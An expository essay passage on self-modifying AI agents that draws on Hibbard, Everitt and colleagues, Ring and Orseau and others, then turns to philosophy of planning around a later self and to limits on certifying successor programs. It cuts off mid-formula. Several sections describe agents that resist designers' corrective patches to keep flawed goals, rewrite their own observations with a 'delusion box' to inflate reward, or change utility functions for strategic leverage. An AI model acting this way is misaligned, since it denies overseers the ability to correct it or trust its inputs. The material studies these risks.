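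Hibbard proved part of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), before Everitt and colleagues did. His agent chooses the pair of action and next policy with the highest value, and his value function is equivalent to the realistic one. His Proposition 4 states that this agent never changes its policy. Suppose that switching to another policy were strictly better. Then after at least one observation, the new policy would have a higher value than the present one. Utility up to that point is the same for both, so the new policy would have to choose a better next pair of action and successor. But the present policy already chooses the best pair, which contradicts the assumption.

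The proof assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. It also assumes that the agent keeps its current policy unless another is strictly better. Hibbard finds this rule reasonable because a change that gains nothing isn't worth the trouble. The Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better, has a similar rule.

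Hibbard's result depends on his rule of declining when the options tie. Everitt and colleagues observe that his statement is also true of ignorant agents. When installing and declining are both worth 8, an ignorant robot with this rule declines, even though it hasn't noticed anything wrong with the patch. Hibbard thus shows that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Theorem 16 shows that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties, which is more useful to anyone building the agent.

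Hibbard also asks whose beliefs a forecast should use. All three value functions use the present belief ρ, which can make a realistic agent turn down an improvement. For example, the earlier patch cut the robot's estimate of the chance of a full battery from 0.8 to 0.3, which made it deliver at once. Under the robot's present belief, recharging is worth 0.81 and delivering 0.6, so it expects to lose 0.21 and refuses the patch, even if 0.3 is the true figure. Hibbard answers that an agent has to judge a better predictor by looking back at its history, not by looking forward with its old predictor. The robot does this when it sees the charger fail and revises its estimate. This kind of learning was always part of the agent's program, so it needs no patch.

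### Offers that pay for the change

Orseau and Ring devised the extreme case, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes. An agent is offered a higher reward than it could get any other way, but accepting leaves it unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts. If the offer turns out to be false, the agent gets a very low payoff and cannot recover.

The 9-point patch is a small version of the gambit. If the robot thinks the payment is genuine with probability q, installing the patch has an expected value of 9q, and the robot should accept when q is above 8/9 (about 0.89). Realistic evaluation doesn't protect the robot from a convincing fraud, because the robot can forecast its idle successor correctly and still be wrong about the payment.

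Other agents would want something different in return. Ring and Orseau distinguish four kinds of agent by their utility functions, and these functions largely determine how each kind would respond to the gambit.

A *reward-seeking agent* judges outcomes by whatever reward signal it receives. It accepts an offer from the environment of the maximum reward at every step in return for the default action.

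A *goal-seeking agent* scores once, when it reaches its goal, and prefers to reach it sooner. It will give up its ability to act in exchange for reaching the goal immediately, because it has nothing to gain by acting afterward.

A *knowledge-seeking agent* aims for observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Money or praise would not tempt it, but a large amount of data it couldn't get any other way might, because it can receive observations even after it stops choosing actions.

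A *prediction-seeking agent* scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It has less reason to accept the offer because, as Ring and Orseau note, a good predictor makes very few errors in a simple environment and so could gain only the few points it would otherwise have missed. It is also unclear whether the simpleton would still be making predictions.

The survival agent scores only while its code matches the original, so it refuses every version of the gambit. Any reward offered for changing its code would add nothing to its score.

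An agent can also benefit from changing its goals in less contrived cases. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an artificial general intelligence whose utility function is at least partly visible to other agents might change that function in order to cooperate, bargain, make promises or threats, or resist blackmail. Suppose the delivery robot's neighbour can read its code, and will open a gate only to robots that value keeping his yard clean. The robot would lose 2 points' worth of deliveries to sweeping and gain 5 from the shortcut through the gate. Realistic evaluation then gives 11 for the new goal and 8 for the old one, so the robot adopts the new goal because doing so serves the old one better. Modification independence fails here because the neighbour responds to the utility function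 itself, and it would probably fail quite often among agents that can inspect one another.

An agent can also cheat without changing its program or its goals. Ring and Orseau give their agents a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The reward-seeking agent uses the box to set its reward to 1. It does this once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeking agent fakes observations of its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself an easily predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, since it learns little from observations it wrote itself.

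Theorem 16 doesn't rule any of this out. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent would decline to set its utility to 1, but they don't show that it would decline to tamper with the chessboard program that sends it rewards. Such tampering would leave its utility function intact but give it false inputs to score.

Hibbard proposes scoring states of the world as the agent's learned model represents them, instead of scoring raw observations. In one example, the agent can observe a switch through its sensor and earns a point each time its action correctly predicts the switch's next setting. It averages 0.875 points a step if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it blocks its sensor, so it keeps watching. His evidence is two small examples, and he notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with a finished model would no longer have this reason to watch.

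### When the designers want the change

Everitt and colleagues list three cases in which a realistic agent does what its utility function recommends and its designers still regret it.

Suppose the robot's function awards a point for every parcel it leaves at any door. The designers notice the mistake and send a patch that counts only the right doors. The patched robot will be slower, leaving perhaps 5 parcels a day instead of 8. The robot judges the patch by its present function, which gives 5 points a day with the patch and 8 without it, so it resists the patch for the same reason it resists the idler. Under the theorem, the agent protects whatever goals it starts with, good or bad. Everitt and colleagues name resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents, and refer to work on *corrigibility*, the study of agents that accept correction.

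Value learning can run into the same trouble. If the robot learns what its owner wants by overwriting its utility function, then a robot that judges by its current function will prefer a successor that has stopped learning. Much depends on how the designers set up the learning. They could instead use a single function of the whole history that awards points for "whatever the owner's behaviour so far suggests she wants". This function never changes, though the score it gives a particular delivery may, just as a Q-learner follows one policy while its table changes. A realistic agent would have no reason to remove that kind of learning merely because it changes the scores.

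The third case is exploration, where designers make an agent act at random occasionally so that it can correct wrong beliefs about the world. Suppose the robot tries a random street one day in ten. It currently believes the random street is usually slower, so a successor that never chooses at random has higher expected utility, and a realistic evaluator will switch to it. This does not contradict Theorem 16, because a policy that wastes one day in ten by the robot's own estimate was never optimal. But it raises the question of what happens when the initial program is slightly imperfect, as any real one would be.

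### Small errors that grow and small errors that don't

Whether an almost perfect agent is almost safe depends on where the imperfection lies, as Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They keep the model of Everitt and colleagues, including modification independence, and weaken the agent in four ways. It may choose slightly suboptimal actions, or it may choose perfectly with a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. For each weakness, they calculate the most value the agent can lose from step t onwards, measured at step t.

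In the table below, γ is 0.9 and the largest possible total is 10. Each error is 0.01 except in the last row, where the agent uses a discount factor of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.9.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.10 at step 23, 1.03 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Each step's score wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
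| Percept probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at any step |
| Discount factor too low | depends on both factors | 4.41 at any step |

Only the first row contains t, because a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. An agent that tolerates an error of ε at step 1 may therefore accept a successor that will lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. This amount grows tenfold about every 22 steps when γ is 0.9 and about every 229 steps when γ is 0.99, so impatient agents deteriorate faster.

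Tětek and colleagues give an example in which each program in a series names the next one, and the loss comes close to the bound. With the numbers in the table, the first 66 programs deliver and all the rest idle. Idling for ever from day 67 loses 10 points as measured on that day, but less than 0.01 as measured on day 1, which is small enough for the first program to accept. A program accurate to within 0.01 on every day would not have idled on day 67, but the robot had replaced that program weeks earlier.

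The bound also applies to the average loss over possible outcomes. Suppose a successor performs well unless the first percept is a particular one with probability 0.001, in which case it earns nothing ever again. The loss is 9 points when that percept occurs and 0.009 on average, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may still accept the successor.

Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way, because the agent still optimises perfectly, but for the wrong thing. Theorem 16 applies in full by the agent's mistaken standard, and each successor will be optimal by that standard too. The loss is at most double the error in the agent's estimates, since it may overrate the plan it picks by that amount and underrate the best plan by the same amount. For a wrong utility function, an error of ε at every step adds up to ε/(1 − γ), and doubling this gives the figure in the table. With a wrong belief, each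 step adds another chance of the predicted events diverging from the true ones, so later scores are less and less reliable.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 puts almost half of its weight on the first three steps, while the correct factor of 0.9 puts about 27 per cent there. The agent may therefore give up long-term reward for a short-term gain and lose 4.41 points out of a possible 10, whether or not it can modify itself. For an agent with all four weaknesses, Tětek and colleagues add up the separate bounds, and only the term for imperfect choice grows.

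Setting ε to zero gives them a shorter proof of Theorem 16. Their version holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. They state that the original claim, which covers every sequence of percepts, has easy counterexamples, but they don't give one. A counterexample would presumably involve a successor that acts badly only after a percept of probability zero, since such behaviour doesn't lower expected utility. Everitt and colleagues require the belief to give every percept a positive probability, and under that requirement the original claim appears to hold.

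These results describe worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly careless agent will deteriorate disastrously over time. They assume a fixed limit on the size of each error, whereas real errors would vary. They also leave open whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own carelessness would be more reluctant to modify itself.

How much the growing loss matters depends on why the robot's program discounts the future. If the robot's owner values a delivery on day 67 at about a thousandth of a delivery today, she loses less than 0.01 points from the handover and has no reason to object. But programmers may also discount the future just to keep the planning manageable, while the owner wants her parcels delivered every day for years. In that case, the robot fails to do what she wants when it stops delivering on day 67, even though it has met its specified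 tolerance.

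## Planning around a later self known to think differently

A robot that uses realistic evaluation treats the actions of `new_code` as facts, like tomorrow's weather, while one that uses ignorant evaluation treats them as choices it can still make. Economists and philosophers have debated for decades which treatment suits a person who knows she will later think differently. In their examples, the later self has other preferences, less willpower or distorted beliefs rather than rewritten code, and the present self can see this coming.

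### Ulysses and three ways to plan

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors steer onto the rocks. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore anything he shouts. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the political theorist Jon Elster treated Ulysses's position as the archetype of such choices.

Suppose that in the harbour Ulysses values hearing the Sirens' song and sailing on untied at 10. He values hearing it while tied to the mast at 9, because the ropes hurt, and hitting the rocks at 0.

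A *naive* planner assumes that his later self will carry out whatever plan he prefers now. A naive Ulysses expects 10, sails without ropes and gets 0.

A *sophisticated* planner predicts what his later self will choose and picks the best plan given that prediction. Ulysses predicts that he would steer onto the rocks if he were free, so he compares a value of 0 for staying free with a value of 9 for being tied up, and asks for the ropes.

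A *resolute* planner adopts a plan and sticks to it, even when he would no longer choose it if he were starting over. A resolute Ulysses sails untied, hears the song, holds his course and gets 10.

The economist Robert Strotz described the naive and sophisticated planners in 1955. Peter Hammond later extended the analysis to decision trees, where a sophisticated planner works backwards from the last choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice.

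Strotz traced the conflict between earlier and later selves to the way people discount the future. Let D(k) be the weight that a person gives to a score k days away. If she can have 6 on one day or 10 on the next, she compares 6 × D(k) with 10 × D(k + 1). Under exponential discounting, D(k) is γ^k, so the ratio between the two weights is always γ and her preference stays the same as the days approach. Under any other rule, the ratio varies, so her preference can change. If D(k) is 1/(1 + k), then ten days ahead she compares 6/11 (0.55) with 10/12 (0.83) and plans to wait for the 10. When the day comes, she compares 6 with 5 and takes the 6. The ratio also varied for the robot that looked only two days ahead, because its weights dropped suddenly to zero, and so it changed its plan about recharging.

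Before Strotz, the economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people preferred to buy coal and alcohol in small amounts, although it was cheaper to keep a stock at home. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* credits Strotz as the first theorist to use inconsistent discounting to explain the need for this sort of commitment. A sophisticated planner will pay extra for the small packets, which a naive planner sees no reason to do.

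People don't seem to be very sophisticated planners. In *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2018) used an experiment that recorded both people's decisions and how they valued the decisions they faced. In the earlier version of the study, *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007), most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

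Resolute choice gets the best result for Ulysses, but it's hard to explain why he would hold his course once he hears the singing and wants to steer towards it. If he sails on anyway, he seems to act against his own preferences, and if the plan has changed what he prefers, he has no conflict left to resolve. McClennen argues in its defence that someone who can rely on his own plans does better over time than someone who must keep spending resources to constrain his later choices.

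This defence works only if the later self gives weight to earlier plans. The robot could write "keep delivering" in its log before running `install(new_code)`, but the note has no effect if `new_code` never reads it. However resolute the robot is now, it therefore has to find out whether `new_code` is resolute too.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers argue about a similar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version to Holly Smith, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed it in an influential 1986 paper. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job, which we can value at 10. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job, worth 5. If she accepts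 and doesn't write the review, the student gets no job, worth 0. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if she accepted, she would freely put it off until it was too late.

PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* makes "able" more precise. She is able to write the review if some schedule of intentions, available to her from now on, would lead her to write it.

*Possibilists* hold that she ought to accept:

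1. Procrastinate can accept and write.
2. She ought to do the best thing she can do over time, which is to accept and write.
3. Anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.
4. So she ought to accept.

*Actualists* hold that she ought to decline:

1. The value of an option is the value of what would happen if she took it.
2. If she accepted, she would not write, so accepting is worth 0.
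3. Declining is worth 5.
4. She ought to take the better of these options, so she ought to decline.

The main objection to possibilism is that someone who follows it can bring about the worst outcome. Procrastinate does her duty by accepting, and the student ends up with nothing. The possibilist verdict stays the same however high the stakes are. Possibilists answer that she also has a *conditional* obligation to decline, given that she won't write. She has this second-best duty only because she is going to neglect the best one.

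The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people for their own vices. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student merely because she is the sort of person who wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a worse case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but actualists still have to conclude that he ought to kill someone today, since one death is better than ten.

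Possibilism can also be lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow. But he will give the money only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Possibilists must allow him to play the games, because playing tonight and giving tomorrow is one of the best courses open to him. Actualists can say he should read Singer, because he won't give the money otherwise.

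Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept part of the possibilist conclusion. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate evaluating options from choosing which set of options to compare. The right set depends on the question. If we ask whether Procrastinate should say yes, the options are saying yes, worth 0, and saying no, worth 5. If we ask what she should do over the coming weeks, the options include saying yes and writing, which is worth 10. She therefore ought to say no, and she also ought to say yes and write.

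She can't do both, which looks like a refutation. Their reply, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that she can still do everything she ought. If she said yes and wrote the review, saying yes would no longer lead to no review, so she would have no reason to say no. This seems to me a fair answer to the charge of contradiction, but it gives up the third possibilist premise, and Procrastinate still doesn't know what to say to the student.

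### What the present self can secure

*Securitists* think the story leaves out something important, namely whether anything Procrastinate does today would get the review written.

Suppose that no intention she could form today would lead her to write, because her resolve always disappears by next week. Securitists then agree with actualists that she ought to decline. But suppose instead that she would fail to write only because she would accept dishonestly, already intending to break her promise. If she sincerely decided today to accept and write, she would write. Accepting and writing is therefore an option now, and securitists say she ought to take it, because she can't use a bad intention as an excuse while she is free to drop it.

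The philosopher Douglas Portmore adds that the attitudes needed to secure an act must be ones a person may reasonably have. In his example, Doug can make sure at 2 pm that he will eat a healthy dinner only by convincing himself, irrationally, that his life depends on it. Portmore concludes that at 2 pm Doug has no obligation to eat the healthy dinner.

Critics object that Portmore's securitism still excuses the vices that present intentions can't overcome. Jacob Ross raises a further problem with the case of Sally, whose character is impeccable until kidnappers corrupt it. Whatever she intends now, she will kill at least one person in five years, and the best she can secure now is that she kills one person instead of two. When the time comes, though, she will be able to kill nobody. So on securitism, she ought as of now to kill one person in five years, but when the day comes she ought not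 to. Ross wants a theory on which Sally ought, at every moment, to do the best she can at that moment, so that it never requires her to kill.

A securitist can reply that Sally can't do anything now to prevent the killing, so she should plan around her later self as she would around anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the idea behind these views is that we should treat the parts of our future we can't secure as we treat other agents' futures.

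Securitism fits the robot fairly well. `decide` chooses whether to install `new_code`, but not the actions that `new_code` will take. If the only patch on offer is the idler, the robot can secure 8 points by declining it or 0 by installing it. If the robot writes the patch itself, its options are the program texts it can write, and it can secure any behaviour it is able to write reliably.

### Possibilism is not a mistaken forecast

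Unlike a naive planner, who gets Procrastinate's future wrong, a possibilist can be certain that Procrastinate won't write, and can bet money on it, while maintaining that Procrastinate ought to accept.

Let p be the probability that she writes if she accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 10p, and beats declining when p is above 0.5. A naive Procrastinate sets p at 1. We could correct her by showing her the last twenty reviews she promised and never wrote. The same evidence would not change a possibilist's mind, because the possibilist may already put p at 0.05 and is making a claim about what she ought to do, not what she will do.

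The gap also shows up in advice. Procrastinate's friend, who knows her habits, should surely tell her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts this and concludes that good advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right.

Ignorant evaluation gives the same value a possibilist would give the best available course, because both ignore what the later self will do. But the ignorant robot uses this value to choose its next action, and ends up with an idle successor. A possibilist doesn't have to recommend planning this way, since the conditional obligation covers what to do about a later self who will fail.

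Possibilism also doesn't seem to support ignorant evaluation when the successor is a different agent. Possibilists count a course of action as available if every step is the agent's own and the agent can take each step after completing the ones before it. If Procrastinate could pass the paper to a lazy colleague who could write an excellent review but wouldn't, no possibilist would count that review among the things Procrastinate can do. By the same reasoning, deliveries that `new_code` could make but won't are not options for `decide`, unless the two programs are one agent. If programs must share a purpose to be one agent, the idler and `decide` are different agents.

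### Whether a chooser can predict the choice

Realistic evaluation requires the robot to predict a choice, and there is an old worry that no one can predict a choice while still making it. Another of Smith's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, shows what can go wrong. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck, and she is about to change lanes illegally without accelerating. Since she is going to change lanes, she should accelerate to disrupt traffic less. Since she isn't going to accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her lane and hits the truck.

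Smith concludes that when Jones decides what to do at a given moment, she shouldn't treat her other free actions at that moment as fixed. She should compare complete combinations of actions, and the best combination is to stay in her lane and not accelerate.

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that while an agent is deliberating, she can't assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between. Levi described this as deliberation crowding out prediction.

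One argument relies on betting. A common way to measure how strongly someone believes a claim is to find the odds at which they will bet on it. Suppose the robot is choosing between delivering, worth 0.6, and recharging, worth 0.81, and we offer it a bet that doubles its stake if it delivers. With a stake of 0.1, delivering and winning the bet is worth 0.7, so the robot refuses the bet and recharges. With a stake of 0.3, the total is 0.9, so it takes the bet and delivers. Its willingness to bet changes even though the odds are the same, so its bets reveal what it values rather than how likely it thinks it is to deliver.

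Levi and Spohn also argued that such probabilities would be useless. To choose between delivering and recharging, the robot needs the value of each, and the probability that it will pick one adds nothing to the comparison.

Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. James Joyce objected that Levi relied on a flawed account of how to measure belief. If bets disturb the belief they are supposed to measure, the problem is with the bets, and the belief may still exist. Joyce also argued that beliefs about our own decisions tend to be self-fulfilling and help to explain how deciding leads to acting, even though they don't justify the choice. Alan Hájek defended the opposite slogan, that deliberation welcomes prediction.

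I think the replies are more convincing, since a person who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years can surely guess what she will order today while she reads the menu. But the robot doesn't need to settle the question, because the arguments of Levi and Spohn apply to an act that the agent can bring about by choosing it now. When `decide` considers what `new_code` will do after installation, it can't win a bet on idling by deciding to idle. It can only choose whether to install the patch. The robot also needs the probability that `new_code` will idle to decide whether a payment for installing the idler is large enough.

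A future self that runs different code can be easier to predict than one that runs the same code. If a robot bets today on what its own code will do tomorrow, tomorrow's robot may change its action to collect the winnings, but a successor whose code gives no weight to the bet won't change its action for that reason.

### Adopting the beliefs of a later self

So far the later self has wanted the wrong things or failed to do the right ones. It may also believe different things, and then the present self has to decide how much weight to give those beliefs. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a simple rule in 1984, which he called *Reflection*. Write Cr0 for a person's present degrees of belief and Cr1 for her degrees of belief at some later time. Then for any claim A and any number r,

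```
Cr0( A | Cr1(A) = r ) = r
```

If an agent supposes that she will later believe A to degree r, she should, under that supposition, believe A to degree r now. Her present belief should therefore equal the average of the beliefs she may come to have, weighted by how likely she is to have them. For example, if tomorrow's weather report has a 0.3 probability of leaving her 0.9 confident of rain and a 0.7 probability of leaving her 0.2 confident, she should be 0.41 confident today.

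David Christensen's counterexample to Reflection involves an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, discusses someone who is certain that she will soon take it. Under Reflection, she should be 99 per cent confident now that she can fly, which is absurd. Memory loss also provides counterexamples. Suppose a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget this dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten. He shouldn't lower his confidence that he is having spaghetti tonight to 0.1 while he is eating it.

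Van Fraassen had an argument for Reflection, though. Anyone who violates it will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of taking LSQ, and puts her chance of being able to fly at 0.01 whether she takes it or not. A bookmaker proceeds as follows:

1. He pays her 1 cent for a ticket that obliges her to pay him a dollar if she can fly. They cancel this sale if she doesn't take the drug.
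2. They bet 49 cents at even odds on the drug. She wins if she takes it, and he wins if she doesn't.
3. If she takes the drug, she now thinks the ticket is worth 99 cents, so he sells it back to her at that price.

If she doesn't take the drug, she loses 49 cents on the second bet. If she does, she gains 1 cent and then 49 cents, but pays 99 cents for the ticket, so she again loses 49 cents. She loses in every case, even though her present view of human flight is sensible.

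Christensen responded that beliefs held at different times don't have to agree, any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs rejects this because, to reason and plan, a person needs more coherence with her later self than she has with a stranger. Briggs argues that the mistake is to think that every Dutch book exposes incoherence.

A person is *incoherent* if her own beliefs conflict, as when she believes both A and not-A. She has *self-doubt* if she believes or suspects she is or will be incoherent. That suspicion isn't itself incoherent, since it may well be true. To tell the two apart, Briggs asks whether a set of bets would lose in every possible world, including worlds where the person's beliefs would not lead her to make them. The bookmaker's set would not. If the woman took the drug but it didn't affect her judgment, she would refuse to buy back the ticket and would be 50 cents ahead,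 assuming she can't fly. The Dutch book therefore exposes self-doubt rather than incoherence, and a person who expects to be drugged ought to doubt herself.

Briggs keeps Reflection for people who have no such doubts. They must meet two conditions for every piece of evidence B that they might receive:

```
(i)   Cr0( Cr0(A | B) = Cr1(A | B) ) = 1
(ii)  Cr0( B | Cr1(B) = 1 ) = 1
```

The first means she is certain she will respond to new evidence as her present beliefs recommend, and the second means she is certain she will learn only truths. Briggs also assumes that she knows her own present beliefs, that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will be her total evidence, and that she can reasonably be certain this way of updating is correct.

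Reflection then follows from ordinary probability theory. If she ends up believing A to degree r, she must have received evidence that she already thought would give A probability r. Averaging A's probability over all such evidence also gives r. Under LSQ, at least one of the two conditions fails, because the drug makes her either misjudge her evidence or accept false evidence.

Few people can be completely certain on both points, so Briggs adds a correction for everybody else:

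```
Cr0( A | Cr1(A) = r ) = r − D
```

D is the amount by which you expect your later belief to be too high. Suppose a persuasive magician will tell you how a fair coin landed and convince you completely. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If he convinces you that it landed heads, the chance that it did is 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.95. Your later belief will be 1, so D is 0.05. For LSQ, D is so large that it cancels the effect of the drug, so expecting to believe that you can fly is no evidence that you can. Briggs grants that the corrected formula is an obvious theorem of probability. It is useful because it breaks a hard question into easier ones.

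The robot can apply it to the patch that lowers its estimate of a full battery from 0.8 to 0.3. Under unqualified Reflection, just learning that the patch is coming should lower the robot's estimate to 0.3 today. But the patched belief may come from a careful test of the charger or from a typing error. Suppose the robot would accept 0.3 if the belief came from the test and keep 0.8 if it didn't. If it gives the test probability w, its estimate becomes 0.8 − 0.5w. When w is one half, the estimate is 0.55 and recharging is still worth more than delivering at once (0.70 against 0.60), so the patch would still make the robot choose badly. The robot agrees with the patch's decision only when w is above about 0.93. In that case it would deliver at once even without installing the patch, because learning about the patch has already lowered its estimate enough.

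Self-doubt can also result from a good decision. Briggs allows that someone might take the drug LSQ because its benefits outweigh its effects on her beliefs. Such a choice resembles what the philosopher Derek Parfit called rational irrationality.

### Dorst's Trust and the value of evidence

Even with Briggs's conditions, Reflection requires a person to match an exact number. Dorst argues in *Evidence* that this is too much to ask of anyone who is unsure what the right belief is, and he proposes a weaker principle that he calls Trust. Dorst's Trust is a rule about beliefs, whereas "trust" has so far referred to whether one agent would prefer to modify another.

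Dorst uses P for the degrees of belief that a person's evidence supports, whatever they are. He imagines a panel of people who share the same evidence. One of them, the expert, has the beliefs that the evidence supports, but may not know that she is the expert. Suppose the panel consists of you and Imani. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and you think it is equally likely to be either of you. Now suppose you learn that the expert is 0.5 confident that Imani is the expert. By Reflection, you should be 0.5 confident too. But Imani is certain, so the expert must be you, and your confidence that it is Imani should fall to 0.

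Learning the expert's exact opinion told you something that the expert hadn't known. Dorst's solution is to defer only to lower limits. In its simple form, for any claim p and threshold t, his principle is

```
P( p | P(p) ≥ t ) ≥ t
```

If you learn that the evidence supports at least 70 per cent confidence in p, you should be at least 70 per cent confident in p. The panel satisfies this rule. If the expert is at least 70 per cent confident that Imani is the expert, the expert must be Imani, and you should be certain of it. The full principle applies the same rule after you learn any further information q. Logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners about mathematics, satisfy a similar rule for their own later beliefs.

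Dorst's Trust principle allows some doubt about what the evidence supports, but limits it. If you should be at least 90 per cent confident that the evidence supports at least 90 per cent confidence in p, then you should be at least 81 per cent confident in p. The principle also rules out his example of Sybil and Phan, who know that one of them is the expert but are each 90 per cent confident that it is the other. The real expert, whose beliefs match the evidence, is therefore confident of a falsehood, and anyone who bet according to those beliefs would be certain to lose.

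Dorst's main argument for the principle concerns free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that a person should always expect to choose at least as well by using free evidence as by ignoring it. Dorst turns this into a condition he calls Value, which is that you should expect the option that better-informed evidence recommends, whatever it turns out to be, to be at least as good as any option you can name now. He proves that Value implies his principle, extended to cover better-informed evidence, and that the two are equivalent in a wide class of models, in which all doubt about what the evidence supports comes from doubt about what one should be certain of. He conjectured that they are equivalent in general.

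The principle implies that if you should be certain of something, you should also be certain that you should be certain of it. Some philosophers will not want to accept this. Dorst answers that weaker principles allow cases like Sybil and Phan.

Dorst applies Value to the option that the evidence recommends by your present values, and assumes that you will carry it out correctly. He sets aside the resources needed to use the evidence and any change it might make to what you care about. An agent that installs a new program as its successor can't set these things aside.

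Suppose the idler patch contains a good forecaster for the charger. On 80 per cent of days it gives a 0.95 chance of a full battery, and on the rest it gives 0.2, which averages out to the robot's own estimate of 0.8. If the robot can read the forecast without installing the patch, it recharges on the good days, which is worth about 0.88, and delivers at once on the bad ones, which is worth 0.6. This averages 0.822, compared with 0.81 for always recharging. If the robot installs the patch, it gets the same forecasts but makes no deliveries, so it should copy the forecaster without installing the rest of the patch.

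## Limits on judging an arbitrary successor program

To copy the forecaster out of the idler patch, the robot must know which part of the code is the forecaster, and to have a reason to refuse the patch, it must know that the patched program idles. So far `decide` has had this knowledge because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent knows what its modifications do. But `new_code` arrives as text, so `decide` has to work out the program's behaviour itself, and no algorithm can do this for every program.

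### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Even whether a program ever finishes can be impossible to find out. If it finishes, running it will show this sooner or later. If it is still running after a week, it may stop tomorrow or never. The *halting problem* is to write a program `halts(p, x)` that always returns a correct yes or no for any program p and input x. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such program exists. Suppose one did. By the recursion theorem, a program can use its own text, so someone could write:

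```
contrary(x):
    if halts(my own text, x):  loop forever
    else:                      stop
```

If `halts` returns yes, `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns no, `contrary` stops. The answer is wrong either way.

A robot that takes a default action whenever its time runs out avoids part of this problem, because `decide` can find out what `new_code` would do on one particular day by running it until the deadline. Halting is also decidable in principle for a machine with finite memory, since it has only finitely many states, but this rarely helps because even 300 bits of memory allow about 10^90 states.

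In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. By *Rice's theorem*, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given patch would ever steer the robot into the canal. Take any program P and input x, and write a patch that delivers parcels every day, runs one more step of P on x each evening, and steers into the canal once P has finished. The robot ends up in the canal exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Limiting how long the patch can compute each day doesn't help, because each day is already easy to check, and the checker has to cover an unlimited number of them.

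Rice's theorem doesn't apply to features of a program's text, such as its length. Even when the question is about behavior, some programs are easy to judge, such as a one-line program that returns "idle".

### The cost of simulating a successor

`decide` could run `new_code` on imagined histories, but there may be very many. Suppose `new_code` needs an hour of computing to plan a day, and each day can end with any of four percepts. There is one history on day 1, four on day 2, sixteen on day 3, and so on. A full forecast of one week takes 5,461 runs, or more than seven months of computing, while using `new_code` for that week takes seven hours. The robot could simulate a random sample of histories instead, but then it learns nothing directly about the rest.

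`decide` can sometimes use a shortcut to predict the actions of `new_code` without running it, such as when `new_code` is the old program with a faster multiplication routine. But no shortcut works for all programs. Suppose a predictor always returned a program's output in less time than the program would take. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own source code and outputs something other than the prediction. This program would finish just after the predictor did, and the prediction would be wrong.

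### A patch that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to systems that propose updates to themselves and pass each proposal through an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a second program that reviews code.

In their model, p is the present program and q is the proposed successor. A function J gives the true score of each program, and there need not be any way to compute it. In the simplest version, J(p) is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise J(p) is 0. The gate is a *certifier* V. It takes p and q, always halts, and returns 1 to approve the update or 0 to reject it. Ideally it would have two properties:

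```
soundness:     if V(p, q) = 1  then  J(q) > J(p)
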